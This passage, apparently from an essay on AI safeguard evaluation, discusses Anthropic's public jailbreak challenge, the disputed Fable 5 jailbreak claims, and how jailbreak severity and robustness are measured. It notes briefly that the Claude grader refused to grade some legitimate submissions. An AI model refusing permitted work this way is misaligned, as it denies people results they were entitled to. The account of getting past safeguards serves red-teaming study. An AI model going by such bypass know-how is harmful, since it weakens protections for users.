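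In the public test, Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. It estimated that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

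The first claimed passes didn't count. On the opening day, VentureBeat reported that a fault in the interface let people move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Later in the week, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025).

Anthropic published the final result on 13 February. Four participants had passed every level, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic accepted one of their jailbreaks as universal and called another borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

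The number of breaks therefore depends on the rule for counting them. Four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a strategy that Anthropic accepted as universal. By Willison's standard there could be many more, since Anthropic's graph shows 339 people passing the first question. That question was about safety precautions, though, so an answer may not have been very dangerous.

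Anthropic had written beforehand that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak but would make getting past them take far more effort, so one success didn't contradict its claim. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, which supports the claim, but no comparable group attacked an unprotected model. Anthropic had also tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded; with them, 4.4% did, which is still about 440 prompts. This test doesn't show how well people who adapt to the defence would do.

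The test was easier than a real attack because participants learned quickly from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker could take longer than a week.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies measures a model's resistance by how long an expert needs to jailbreak it. His team jailbroke every model it tested, but the time needed for some rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Athalye and colleagues had argued that slowing an attack down doesn't make an image defence more robust. That is right for claims about true robust accuracy, but a company that monitors its users can benefit from the delay because it has more time to notice an attack and respond.

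### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 routes sensitive requests to an older model, so a screenshot may not show which model wrote the answer.

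A second claim had much larger consequences. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

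Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method worked but classes it as minor, because the company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. That finding is a reasonable argument that the bypass did little to help attackers, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked. Anthropic had set the safeguard to block even some requests that were probably harmless, and the method still got past it.

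The company also noted that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the famous Log4Shell vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the vulnerability, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. Such a scale can help a company decide what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of a safeguard's robustness because the score can fall even if the safeguard hasn't improved.

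Before restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Someone who tried the method in July would probably have failed, but that wouldn't have cast doubt on the June report. Rando and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version they are testing. Anyone who has an image defence's old weights and the altered images can repeat the check years later, but if a model runs only on a company's servers, they need the company to keep the old version and give them access to it.
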